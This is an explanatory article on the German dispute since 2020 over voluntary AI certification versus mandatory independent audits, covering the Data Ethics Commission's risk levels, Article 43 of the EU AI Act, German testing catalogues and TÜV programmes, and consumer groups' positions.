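# Voluntary AI certification or mandatory audits: the German dispute since 2020

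## What certificates, seals and audits are, and what EU law requires

Since about 2020, German ministries, consumer organisations, testing companies and researchers have argued over who should check an AI system before a company or public authority uses it on people, and whether the law should make the check compulsory. The maker can check the system itself, choose to pay an independent tester, or be required by law to pay one. Few of them want the same answer for every system, so much of the argument is about which systems should need which kind of check.

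AI systems already do much everyday sorting and deciding. When Germany's federal government commented on the EU's plans for AI regulation in 2020, it mentioned virtual assistants, spam filters, recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnostics. The stakes differ widely, since a faulty spam filter hides an email, while a faulty recruitment tool can keep someone out of a job without that person ever learning why. The EU's AI Act has been law since 2024. Ruschemeier and Bareis, in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*, call it the first legally binding act to regulate AI across all sectors.

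### Who checks, and with what result

A conformity assessment checks whether a product or system meets set requirements, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the provider's own rulebook. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, a white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel for the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the provider examines its own product. In a second-party assessment the buyer examines it, and in a third-party assessment a body independent of both does.

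A company that develops software for ranking job applicants can test whether the software places women below equally qualified men. An employer can run the same test before signing the contract, and so can a testing company that neither sells nor buys the software. These testers have different interests in the result.

Assessments also differ in what they produce, if anything. The loosest instrument is a self-commitment, in which a company or trade association makes a legally non-binding declaration that it will follow certain rules. A quality seal (Gütesiegel) is a label indicating that a product has certain properties. Anyone may create one, but usually several manufacturers in a sector write the criteria together. For certification, an independent body must confirm in writing, usually for a limited period, that a product, process or person meets stated requirements. Most certification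 is voluntary, but the law can require it, as it does for many medical devices.

Official approval (Zulassung) goes further. An institution acting for a public authority tests the product against requirements in the law itself, and the product cannot be put on the market without approval. New car models need a type approval of this kind, and the TÜV tests them for the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority. In the strictest case, the state bans a system or particular uses of it.

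A mandatory audit is any third-party assessment or official inspection that the law requires. Such an audit can also end in a certificate, so "certification or audits" is a slightly misleading name for the dispute, which is mainly about whether assessment should be voluntary for the provider.

The TÜV companies, which most Germans know from the periodic inspection of their cars, sell voluntary certificates and also carry out tests that the law requires. A certificate is more credible if someone has checked the certifier, which in Germany is the job of the DAkkS, the national accreditation body. Its accreditation runs for a limited time and, according to Heesen and colleagues, includes a review of the certifier's test catalogues. For some official tasks, a state agency such as the Federal Office for Information Security takes the place of the DAkkS. A tester that wants to carry out assessments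 under EU law also needs a state to designate it as a notified body for the law in question.

Certificates, seals and audits are of little use without definite criteria to test against. In November 2020 Heesen and colleagues found hardly any recognised AI standards concrete enough to serve as the basis of a certificate. *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* (Weindauer and von Janowski, 2024), a presentation from the TÜV companies' joint AI laboratory, still listed the shortage of standardised test methods among the difficulties, along with the speed at which developers change their systems.

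### Criticality: the five levels of 2019

The German debate took much of its vocabulary from the Datenethikkommission (Data Ethics Commission), which the federal government appointed in July 2018. According to *Evaluierung* (2020), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), the commission's members came from business, research and civil society and included the vzbv itself. The final report had 240 pages and made 75 recommendations, according to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019).

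The Data Ethics Commission's central term was criticality (Systemkritikalität), which it based on a system's potential for harm, defined as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Severity depends on what is at stake (such as privacy, or life and health), how badly a mistake would hurt an individual, and how many people it would reach. It also includes damage to society, which can far exceed the sum of individual losses. Probability depends partly on whether the effects are reversible and partly on the software's role in the decision.

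The Data Ethics Commission distinguished decisions by how much they leave to people. In recruitment, a decision is algorithm-based if an employee reads a computed score alongside the application, algorithm-driven if the ranking leaves the employee little real choice, and algorithm-determined if the software sends out rejections on its own. The same product can therefore be more or less critical depending on how an employer uses it. The Commission wanted regulators to judge the whole arrangement, including the people involved.

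It then proposed five levels, with stricter rules at each step up.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | For example transparency duties, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, checks after launch, audits |
| 3 | Regular or clear | In addition, for example, approval before launch |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, for example, a live interface for continuous official monitoring |
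| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

The scheme covers all algorithmic systems, not only AI, and most of them need no regulation under it, according to a summary by IRDT (2021), a law and technology institute in Trier. A spam filter would presumably sit at level 1. The measures at higher levels are more options for lawmakers than fixed rules. At level 3, for example, approval procedures "can" be justified. The levels are also more about how strict a check should be than about who should do it. Level 2 includes audits, but the word "audit" could mean a check by either a hired tester or an official.

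### What the federal government asked for in June 2020

The Datenethikkommission wanted an EU regulation built on these levels. In a white paper of February 2020, the European Commission considered a simpler scheme, with special requirements only for high-risk AI. A system would count as high-risk only if both its sector and its intended use carried significant risks, with some exceptions. The vzbv objected that this scheme was binary and would miss risky uses outside the chosen sectors, such as software that analyses people's social media data to help decide who gets access to an online marketplace. The federal government shared part of the criticism. It asked for more than two levels and questioned the double test of sector and use.

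The Bundesregierung took different positions on checking high-risk and low-risk systems. For high-risk systems, it supported a compulsory "objective" conformity assessment before the product or service reaches the EU market, and another after any substantial change. It agreed with the European Commission that systems that continue to learn need repeated assessments. Where product law already provided for a test, the authorities could use that test and adapt its requirements. The government conceded that such procedures take time and cost money. It wanted support for smaller firms and was willing to consider exceptions, such as for research or a quick market launch during a pandemic.

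For low-risk systems, the government welcomed a voluntary label open to public bodies and associations as well as companies. Holders would have to renew it regularly. Bodies recognised across Europe would award it, national authorities would supervise it, and anyone who misused it would face enforceable penalties. The government called this a Gütesiegel, but those conditions make it closer to certification than to a seal that anyone can create.

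The word "objective" does not by itself mean independent, and the government did not specify that a third party had to carry out the high-risk assessment. A TÜV test would satisfy the wording, but a rigorous self-assessment against fixed criteria arguably would too. The EU later chose self-assessment for most of the sensitive uses.

### Article 43 of the AI Act, step by step

The AI Act sets strict duties for high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The second is through the EU product laws listed in Annex I. AI covered by a law in the first part of that list is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component, and if the law requires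 a third-party assessment of the product. Article 43 determines who checks that a high-risk system complies with the Act.

A spam filter is on neither list, so the Act does not require a conformity assessment for it. Its maker can still buy a voluntary certificate.

For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider assesses itself, which the Act calls internal control. *Annex VI*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the legal text, requires the provider to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirm that its development process and monitoring after launch match that documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, this procedure does not involve a notified body.

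The tool that ranks job applicants belongs to this group, so its maker may declare it compliant based on its own assessment. Some recruitment software is exempt from the high-risk classification. Weindauer and von Janowski list the exemptions, which include systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that puts CVs into a uniform layout might qualify. A ranking tool is unlikely to, because the exemptions do not cover systems that profile people.

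Biometric systems are the only group in Annex III for which a notified body can be compulsory. A company that sells face recognition for picking individuals out of a stadium crowd, for example, may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give providers who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. The same choice is open to a company that has applied common specifications, which the European Commission can issue where suitable standards are lacking. The company must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has ignored the standard or followed only part of it, or if it has not used available specifications. Where the EU has published a standard with a restriction, a notified body is required only for the restricted part.

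The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The company may choose any notified body, unless the system is for a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution. In those cases a market surveillance authority, which is a public supervisor, carries out the examination.

Somewhat oddly, when standards are lacking, the face-recognition company must use an outside tester, while the recruitment company still does its own assessment.

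AI inside products that EU law already regulates goes through the product's own assessment procedure. In 2026 the EU rewrote the paragraph of Article 43 that sets this rule, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new wording. For example, the manufacturer of a medical device such as software that looks for tumours in scans goes through the assessment that medical device law prescribes, usually with a notified body. The assessors check the AI requirements and the quality management system in the same procedure. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may carry out these checks, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

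Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it follows all the relevant harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The new wording makes clear that an AI safety component alone does not oblige a manufacturer to involve a third party. This limits the extra work for testing companies, since AI gives them more to examine in existing product tests but does not create a test where product law required none.

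The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to the second part of Annex I, next to cars and aircraft, where each sector's own rules govern AI. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, a machine builder should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The amendment also makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for any third-party assessment that Article 43 requires when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or runs one within a very large online platform or search engine. Notified bodies do the testing on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them.

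A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if its current user simply keeps using it. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider settled and documented in advance do not count as substantial. This is less strict than the repeated assessments that the German government endorsed in 2020.

The European Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to recruitment, credit and the other Annex III uses that now rely on self-assessment. It can do so by delegated act, which requires no new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity, and the European Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months. Anyone in Germany who wants compulsory independent tests for these systems can therefore pursue them without reopening negotiations on the AI Act.

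The Data Ethics Commission reported on 23 October 2019, and the European Commission published its white paper on 19 February 2020. The vzbv criticised the white paper on 29 April, and the federal government responded to it on 29 June. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council adopted it on 21 May 2024. An amendment of 8 July 2026, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

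## The case for voluntary certification

Supporters of voluntary certification argue that many AI systems can do little harm, and that compulsory tests for all of them would cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone. They see certificates mainly as a way to help good products sell. Many buyers cannot judge an AI system themselves, so they have trouble telling careful developers from careless ones. A certificate from a credible tester helps them do so, and developers who expect it to win them customers will pay for the test even if the law doesn't require it.

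Heesen and colleagues made the best-known German case for voluntary certification in their white paper of November 2020. They expected certificates to build trust and help people decide which systems to use. They also hoped for better products, in line with European values. Acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, announced the white paper in *Certification of AI* (2020), where Jessica Heesen said that certification might even "become the trigger for new developments". The TÜV companies make a similar case for their own certificates. In the press release *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* (September 2026), the association TÜV-Verband promised companies solid proof of quality to show to customers and business partners.

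The argument about burdens mostly concerns small firms. A large company can spread the cost of a test over many products, while a start-up may have one product and no income yet. Heesen and colleagues warned that certification could keep start-ups and small firms out of the market. They also feared that research and development could fall behind if competitors switched to technologies that need no certificate. The electrical engineering association VDE argued in *Prüfbare KI-Qualität* (2025) that firms with little staff and money benefit most from a voluntary standard, because it helps them develop and market a system. This argument is weaker if big customers come to expect a certificate, because a small firm will then have to buy one whether or not the law requires it.

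### Two tests of criticality

Heesen and colleagues took the idea of criticality from the Datenethikkommission and turned it into two tests. The first is how much harm a system could do in a particular use. The second is how much room people have to act, for example by avoiding the system or overruling it.

The harm test largely follows the Datenethikkommission's combination of probability and severity, but puts particular emphasis on a system's connections to other systems. These connections often raise the criticality, because a fault can spread through them, but they can also lower it if the other systems catch the mistakes.

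The test of people's room to act covers whether they can switch off a function, whether they have the information to do so, and whether they could use a rival product. Someone who dislikes one music service's recommendations can move to another, but a school-leaver cannot avoid an algorithm that allocates all the places on a course.

A robot vacuum cleaner shows why applying the two tests requires judgement. It works while its owner is out, so the owner cannot intervene, but this hardly matters if the worst outcome is a dirty floor. The robot becomes more critical if it collects data about the home and sends them to the manufacturer. Heesen and colleagues also warned against simply offsetting one test against the other, because a system that could kill someone remains a serious matter even if its user has many ways to intervene.

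The white paper leaves lawmakers to set the thresholds between criticality levels after a public debate. Where the state makes certification compulsory, it would also rate the criticality or decide who does. Where certification is voluntary, the company or developer would do the rating. A company could then decide that its own product is harmless and needs no test, so much depends on whether the state has already listed the critical uses, as the white paper asks it to do.

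### From spam filters to biometric identification

Heesen and colleagues arranged the possible checks by criticality, with the state more involved at each step. The table simplifies their scheme and adds their examples.

| Criticality | Check | Compulsory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | None, or whatever the maker chooses, including certification | No | Spam filter, plagiarism detector |
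| Low to medium | Declaration or self-commitment by the maker, or a check by the buyer | Yes | – |
| Medium | Certification by an accredited independent body | Yes | Allocation of study places |
| High | Certification by a public authority | Yes | Credit scoring by firms with great market power |
| Very high | Official approval | Yes | Autonomous driving |
| Highest | Ban or restriction | Yes | Remote biometric identification |

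The maker of a spam filter can do nothing, pay for a certificate or use a quality seal. The KI-Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, had a seal by 2020. Its members promised to respect principles such as transparency, security, data protection and impartiality. Heesen and colleagues found the list of criteria incomplete and not detailed enough, but accepted it as a first step. They repeated the federal government's conditions for voluntary labels and added that there should not be more seals than buyers could keep track of.

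At the next step, the law places obligations on the maker but does not yet require an outside check. For instance, it might require companies in a sector to agree on their own rules.

Independent certification becomes compulsory with systems like the one that allocates study places. The white paper does not work through this example, but both tests support the requirement, because a faulty allocation can change the course of someone's life and applicants cannot apply through a different algorithm. With credit scoring, the condition about market power presumably reflects the second test. A customer turned down by a small lender can try elsewhere, but this is much harder if most lenders rely on one dominant scoring company. Here Heesen and colleagues thought a private certifier was not enough and wanted a public authority to carry out the certification.

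They wanted self-driving cars to require official approval, as other new car models do. They said the state could ban or restrict remote biometric identification, which means picking people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

The white paper supports purely voluntary certification only at the lowest level. It is also stricter than the AI Act on two of its own examples, the allocation of study places and credit scoring. Both fall under Annex III, where the Act lets providers assess themselves. For credit scoring, the white paper supports compulsory independent tests.

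### What a certifier would examine, and how often

Every certified system would have to meet six minimum criteria:

- transparency, including clear responsibility and decisions that others can trace and check
- safety and reliability
- avoidance of unintended effects on other systems, people and the environment
- equal treatment without discrimination
- protection of privacy and personal rights
- self-determination, so that people know when they are dealing with AI and what they can do about it

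A maker could also have the certifier examine criteria that the basic certificate does not require. Heesen and colleagues compared these additional criteria to a gold standard. They cover open interfaces, ease of use and good working conditions, sustainability, and clear labelling of the system's limits.

Some of the questions attached to these criteria are precise enough to test, including whether predictions are "well calibrated". If a well-calibrated credit model gives each of 1,000 people in a group a 10 percent risk of default, about 100 of them should default. For other questions, such as whether the system is transparent, the tester has to decide what counts as a yes.

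The certifier can examine the finished product, the process behind it, or both. A product certificate covers features including the algorithm, the training data and the system's effects on people. A process certificate covers how the company developed and introduced the system, for example whether it has internal controls against discrimination. Heesen and colleagues recommended product certification or a combination of the two. They were sceptical about certifying individual developers because the benefit might not justify the expense.

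Supporters of voluntary certification looked to Malta as a model. In 2018, it set up a public authority to certify new technology. Applicants submit a "blueprint" describing the system's purpose, functions and limits. A licensed auditor then checks whether the system works as described and whether a person can step in if it malfunctions. The authority decides whether to grant the certificate and repeats the check periodically.

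Repeated certification matters most for systems that continue to learn after launch, since the version the certifier tested may no longer exist a year later. Heesen and colleagues wanted these systems to be recertified regularly, like the periodic inspection of cars. The intervals could lengthen if nothing suspicious happened, or if the maker could prove that further learning would not make the system less safe. Recertification would be compulsory after a recall.

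To keep costs down, the certifier could store a copy of the certified version and compare it with the current one. If a carmaker improves only its lane-keeping assistant, the certifier might retest only that component, although it would also have to check for problems between the new component and the old ones. The white paper says that benchmark results from the manufacturer might even be enough for some recertifications. That would save money, but the manufacturer would then be doing part of a check that is meant to be independent.

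Jörn Müller-Quade, another editor of the white paper, complained in acatech's announcement that certification is often too slow. He said companies sometimes stop developing conventional software because a new certificate would cost too much. He wanted AI certificates to remain valid "regardless of technological progress", which is hard to reconcile with regular retesting. Process certification partly resolves this conflict because a later change to the product does not affect how the company works, though a company with good procedures can still release a bad product.

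### The KI-Prüfkatalog: from criteria to a test

A criterion like "equal treatment" is of little use to a certifier until someone turns it into a procedure. The Fraunhofer institute IAIS, whose head Stefan Wrobel had co-edited the white paper, published such a procedure in 2021. The KI-Prüfkatalog (AI test catalogue) by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* ("guide to designing trustworthy AI"), covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security, and data protection. Developers can use the catalogue while building a system as well as for testing it afterwards.

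The assessment begins with a profile of the system's functions, structure and intended use. The assessor then rates the need for protection in each dimension, meaning how serious a failure in that dimension would be. Each dimension contains one or more risk areas. For each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets targets, chooses criteria for judging whether the system meets them, and documents the measures the developer has taken. These measures fall into four groups: data, the AI component itself, its embedding in the wider software and workflow, and operation after launch. The assessor then uses all of this to build an argument that the risks are under control.

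The tool that ranks job applicants, for example, has a high need for protection on fairness, because people can lose the chance of a job. The risk identified in the analysis is that the tool may have learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. The target is for equally qualified men and women to reach the shortlist about equally often, and the criterion is a gap of no more than five percentage points (an invented figure).

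The assessor runs the tool on 100 men and 100 women with equivalent qualifications. The tool shortlists 30 of the men and 22 of the women, a gap of eight percentage points, so it fails. The developer discovers that the tool marks people down for career breaks, corrects the training data and retrains the model. In a second test, the tool shortlists 27 men and 25 women. The developer also changes the software so that recruiters can see the reasons for a ranking and overrule it, and plans to repeat the test every three months. Together, the documented results and measures support the argument that the tool treats men and women fairly enough. The original version would have passed with a limit of ten points, so whoever sets the limit has a lot of influence over the result.

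Poretschkin and colleagues treat changes over time as a separate risk area within fairness. The ranking tool might pass today and fail after the employer starts recruiting in another country. After examining both risk areas, the assessor sums up the fairness dimension and then considers all six dimensions together. This last step is useful because the dimensions can conflict. Testing for a gap between men and women requires data on applicants' sex, but collecting as little data as possible is better for data protection.

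### MISSION KI: a standard without a seal

Acatech also leads MISSION KI, a national initiative on AI and the data economy that the federal digital ministry is funding with a total of 32 million euros. One of its tasks was to develop a voluntary standard for AI below the high-risk threshold. The AI Act imposes at most transparency duties on these systems, so their makers have few official criteria to follow. VDE says it wrote the standard with Fraunhofer IAIS, the TÜV companies' AI laboratory (TÜV AI.Lab), the consultancy PwC Germany and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. They presented it in Berlin on 26 November 2025, together with an online testing portal.

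Like the KI-Prüfkatalog, the standard has six quality dimensions, including transparency, non-discrimination and reliability. Each dimension has criteria, and each criterion has measures that a company can check. The rating again starts with an analysis of protection needs, to determine which requirements matter most in a given use. A company assessing a chatbot that answers questions about a shop's opening hours would probably concentrate on reliability and do less work on discrimination. The portal guides the company through the assessment step by step. At the end, a report records how far the system meets the requirements and where the company could improve it.

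This is a self-assessment by the company, although testing organisations helped to write the questions. VDE nevertheless calls the result structured proof of quality and suggests that companies show it to investors and customers or submit it with bids for public contracts. Public buyers could then compare products by the same criteria. The comparison would work less well if some bidders rated themselves more generously than others, and every bidder has an obvious reason to be generous.

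The partners seem to have planned a seal at first. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* introduces the project under the heading "Voluntary AI quality label", but the text then describes a minimum quality standard. The VDE announcement of November 2025 mentions the standard, the portal and the report, but no seal. A company that completes the assessment therefore gets a document to show to business partners, but no product label for consumers to look for.

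### Three TÜV certificates from 2027

The TÜV companies plan to sell the independent confirmation that MISSION KI lacks. On 26 November 2026, the TÜV-Verband announced in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that the companies' first joint AI certification programme would go into regular use in 2027. In September it had promised certificates from the end of 2026. The association also campaigns for compulsory tests, and its *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* calls for independent testing of the most advanced AI models under a binding international framework.

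The TÜV AI.Lab developed three certificates, which companies can choose separately. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes what each one covers:

- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- **AI Risk Coverage** deals with the risks of a specific use. The testers examine documents and visit the provider to see how it limits those risks.
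- **AI Assurance** adds technical tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that advises families on nursing care. For AI Risk Coverage, the testers might ask how the company prevents wrong advice about medicines, read its records and check on site that staff follow the procedure. For AI Assurance, they might also give the assistant misspelt or contradictory questions and see what it answers. The two certificates would support different claims, because a company can have a convincing procedure on paper and still sell a system that fails when a user phrases a question oddly.

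The software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care) took part in the pilot phase. According to Hesse, their experience will feed into the final test criteria. The police are an interesting choice because the AI Act classes many uses of AI in law enforcement as high-risk. A voluntary certificate would not exempt a provider from the assessment the Act requires, but it could add an outside opinion where the Act accepts a self-assessment.

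For low-risk systems, AI Core Check largely overlaps with the MISSION KI standard, which the TÜV AI.Lab helped to write. A small firm could work through the MISSION KI portal on its own and pay for a TÜV test only when a customer asks for independent confirmation. The firm and its customers make that choice, and a job applicant or patient who is affected by the system but does not buy it has no part in it.

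## The case for mandatory independent audits

A voluntary certificate helps the company that sells an AI system and the customer that buys it. Supporters of mandatory audits worry more about the people the system scores. A loan applicant does not choose the bank's scoring software and may never hear of it. The bank could ask for a certificate, but it mainly wants to know whether the software predicts defaults. Software can do that well on average and still treat some group of applicants badly.

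### Why supporters distrust self-assessment

In *Sachverständigenstellungnahme*, Müller (2022), speaking for the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch, told the Bundestag's digital committee that people often do not know when an AI system affects them, and seldom know enough about the system to contest its results. She argued that EU data protection law does not solve this problem, because its rule on automated decisions does not cover cases in which a person makes the final decision with the help of AI.

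More openness would only partly help. Martini (2019), in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, an expert opinion for the vzbv, argued that outsiders can rarely check a system because some learning systems reach their results in ways that are almost impossible to trace, and because trade-secret law usually keeps the code closed. Even published code would be of limited use, since few people could understand it. Martini, a law professor who also sat on the Datenethikkommission, concluded that the average consumer needs someone else to check these systems.

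A provider knows its system best, but if it assesses itself, it decides whether its own product may go on the market. Müller noted that many providers are companies with a strong interest in getting it there. In its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), submitted to the same hearing, the TÜV-Verband wrote that, in its members' experience with other products, manufacturers often lack the expertise or equipment for a full test. If that is also true of AI, even an honest provider could overlook discrimination in its own system.

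Mandatory audits matter most for companies that would never volunteer, because a careless company has little reason to pay a tester to find its faults. Careful companies expect to pass and can advertise the result. Martini had similar doubts about voluntary codes of conduct, since many earlier codes were vague, carried no penalties and largely repeated the law. He saw more promise in a rule from German company law requiring companies to declare whether they follow a corporate governance code and justify any departure from it.

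These arguments support some kind of outside check but don't settle whether it should come before sale or during use. The vzbv has changed its position on that question over the years.

### The vzbv's position from 2019 to 2025

In May 2019, a few months before the Datenethikkommission reported, the vzbv's *Algorithmenkontrolle* proposed a control system under state authority that would cover only systems that could harm individuals or society. The criteria included how much consumers depend on a system for access to a product or market, and how powerful its operator is.

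Under the vzbv's proposal, particularly sensitive systems, for instance in healthcare or self-driving cars, would need approval or a check by a supervisory body before launch. Operators of other systems would have to keep checking during use that those systems complied with the law, and the authorities could verify those checks. The vzbv's English summary, *Algorithmic decision making for the benefit of consumers*, says the authorities could respond to a breach with anything from an order to modify the system to "an outright ban".

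The inspections would go deeper as the risk rose. With a lender's scoring software, an authority might begin by submitting invented applications through an interface, without looking inside the system, to see whether women got worse scores than otherwise identical men. If the risk was higher, it could examine the training data and recalculate the lender's reported error rates. At a still higher risk level, it could review the code and how the model had learned. The vzbv conceded that a suspicious test result does not always prove a fault, and it asked lawmakers to decide how much such results should count as evidence. To protect trade secrets, experts sworn to secrecy could examine the system in private.

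Certification had a smaller place in this plan. The vzbv thought certificates could guide buyers, and it wanted the law to allow compulsory certification for especially risky uses. It also warned that certificates lose their value to consumers when there are too many, particularly if the standards behind them are opaque. The state could entrust some of the testing to private bodies such as the TÜV.

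Martini described two legal forms for involving private testers. A private company could assist an authority, which would supervise the work and make every decision. Alternatively, a law could give a private body its own official powers, as with the TÜV's vehicle inspections. Either way, the testers would see companies' trade secrets, so he wanted strong legal safeguards. He also thought a single certification before launch was of limited use for software that keeps changing, and preferred audits throughout a system's life.

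The European Commission's white paper then moved the debate to Brussels. The vzbv's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a comment dated 11 May, called for effective control by independent auditors but did not specify who should carry out the pre-sale assessment. It also asked for a European unit of technical experts to help national authorities with tasks such as checking whether a provider had carried out its compulsory assessment diligently.

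The vzbv also returned to its example of software that screens users of an online marketplace through social media. Airbnb held a patent on such software, although it was unclear how far the company used it. The vzbv feared that the software might class a restaurant owner who advertises wineries as an alcoholic, or link a journalist who investigates forced prostitution to pornography. Other harms, such as slightly higher prices for single parents, are small for each person but large in total. Few people would go to court over such a small sum, which is one reason Martini wanted consumer associations to be able to sue over algorithmic decisions.

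The vzbv made its most far-reaching demand on 5 August 2021, after the European Commission had proposed self-assessment for most high-risk systems. The vzbv's *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021) asked for third-party assessment of every high-risk system under Annex VII of the draft, which sets out the notified-body procedure. The assessment would be compulsory on two occasions:

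- when the provider first brings the system to market
- later, if there are well-founded indications that the system no longer meets the requirements, for example because someone has changed it or uses it in another context

The vzbv also wanted civil-society organisations to have the right to request audits of high-risk systems already in use. Consumer, labour, human rights and environmental groups with the necessary expertise could turn to a notified body if they had reasonable indications that a system broke the law or did significant harm. For example, if a consumer advice centre heard from many people with foreign names whom the same scoring software had marked down, it could request an audit without first persuading a public authority to act. The provider would have to give access to its data and records, and the notified body would have to publish its findings, but the vzbv did not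 say who would pay for the audit.

The vzbv's main argument against self-assessment was that harmonised standards cannot capture subtle discrimination. Decisions about how to collect, clean or combine data can disadvantage a group, and it may take people from several disciplines to notice. Yet the vzbv also wanted external assessments to be based on established standards, so outside auditors would have to look beyond those standards to find the discrimination it feared providers would miss.

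The vzbv pointed to the CE marking, with which manufacturers declare that a product meets EU rules. Some manufacturers had put it on products that broke those rules, including some that endangered lives. This is fair evidence that an unchecked label can mislead, but a manufacturer willing to cheat might also evade a compulsory test. The vzbv also cited a survey in which 85 percent of German consumers said that AI systems should reach the market only after independent auditors had assessed their safety. Only 17 percent thought a provider's own assessment was enough. The survey came from the TÜV-Verband, whose members would do the testing, and it measured what people want rather than whether audits prevent harm.

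Fourteen months later, the vzbv proposed a weaker requirement in *Compliance with AI-rules* (20 October 2022). The provider of any system listed in Annex III would be able to choose whether to involve an outside body, as long as the system met all relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, an external assessment would be compulsory. The AI Act now has a similar rule, but only for biometric systems.

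| Proposal or law | If the system meets all relevant harmonised standards | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of August 2021 | Notified body | Notified body |
| Proposal of October 2022 | Provider chooses | External body |
| AI Act | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |

The vzbv did not explain the change in its announcement. The European Parliament and the Council were about to settle their positions, so the vzbv may have been looking for a compromise they could accept. The new proposal is hard to reconcile with its 2021 argument that standards miss discrimination, because a provider that had followed every standard could now check its own system for that discrimination. The proposal was still much stricter than the law that followed.

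The vzbv also wanted every provider to be able to get a voluntary outside assessment, whatever the risk level. Small and medium-sized providers would pay lower fees, which would help them win consumers' trust and offset their disadvantages against large competitors. Supporters of voluntary certification make much the same commercial argument.

By autumn 2025, the AI Act was in force and Germany was late in setting up its supervision. The vzbv's *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2025), dated 8 October, responded to a government draft of the German implementing law. It makes recommendations on supervision and on people's rights when AI systems are in use, but does not call for third-party assessment. The omission does not show that the vzbv had dropped that demand, because a German law cannot change Article 43 of the AI Act.

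The draft put the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, in charge of receiving complaints. The vzbv wanted a simple online portal that people could keep using after the agency had passed their case to another authority. It also asked lawmakers to make clear that the authorities must enforce the right to an explanation of a high-risk AI decision. An independent advisory board with members from research, business and civil society would alert the authorities to new problems, and associations could go to court over breaches of the AI Act. These measures would help loan applicants only after they had been rejected, by making it easier to find out what had happened and complain.

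### AlgorithmWatch and public scrutiny

AlgorithmWatch also put much of its effort into what happens after systems are sold. Müller wanted outside scrutiny of high-risk systems and named two ways to achieve it. The law could require external audits, or it could make the assessments public so that researchers, journalists and civil-society groups could examine them without a hired auditor.

Müller doubted that anyone could judge a system properly without looking at where and why an organisation uses it. Even with better training data, software that forecasts burglaries might predict accurately and still lead the police to stop far more people in one neighbourhood than in others. She therefore wanted organisations that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before and during each new use, and to publish the results.

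Her other demands, which drew partly on a joint statement signed by more than 120 organisations, concern information and complaints:

- People affected by a high-risk system would have a right to know about it and to receive an explanation of its results.
- They, or organisations acting for them, could complain to a national authority and request an investigation.
- The planned EU database would show who uses each high-risk system, where and for what purpose, as well as which systems are on sale.
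- Public authorities would have to register every AI system they use, whatever its risk.

The German government supported the last of these. Researchers could use the database to study which systems organisations actually use. Müller considered such research necessary for understanding the systems' effects on society.

Audits before sale and complaints during use catch different problems. An audit can stop a faulty system before it harms anyone, but auditors find only the faults they think to test for. Complaints can reveal harm that no tester expected, but only if the people affected notice it and know where to report it.

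### Who writes the standards, and who takes part in the audit

Under the AI Act, independent auditors (notified bodies) will largely test against the harmonised standards. If the standards overlook a form of discrimination, an auditor that follows them closely may overlook it too. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, therefore treats gaps in the standards and gaps in the audits together.

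Berendt and colleagues objected that private standards organisations end up making decisions about fundamental rights. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. Large international companies can afford to take part in the technical committees, whereas civil-society groups often have only observer status. The AI Act calls for balanced participation, but they pointed out that the wording is not binding. The European Commission had also commissioned the standards in May 2023, before the Act was in force. Müller had made a similar complaint the year before, adding that standards bodies often know little about fundamental rights.

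Berendt and colleagues recommended mandatory audits by independent third parties, with repeat audits and monitoring throughout a system's life. They also wanted participatory audits that include the communities a system affects. For example, auditors of the tool that ranks job applicants might ask older applicants and people with disabilities about their experiences before deciding what to test. Finally, they called for better ways to obtain redress and a stronger role for civil society and researchers in writing standards.

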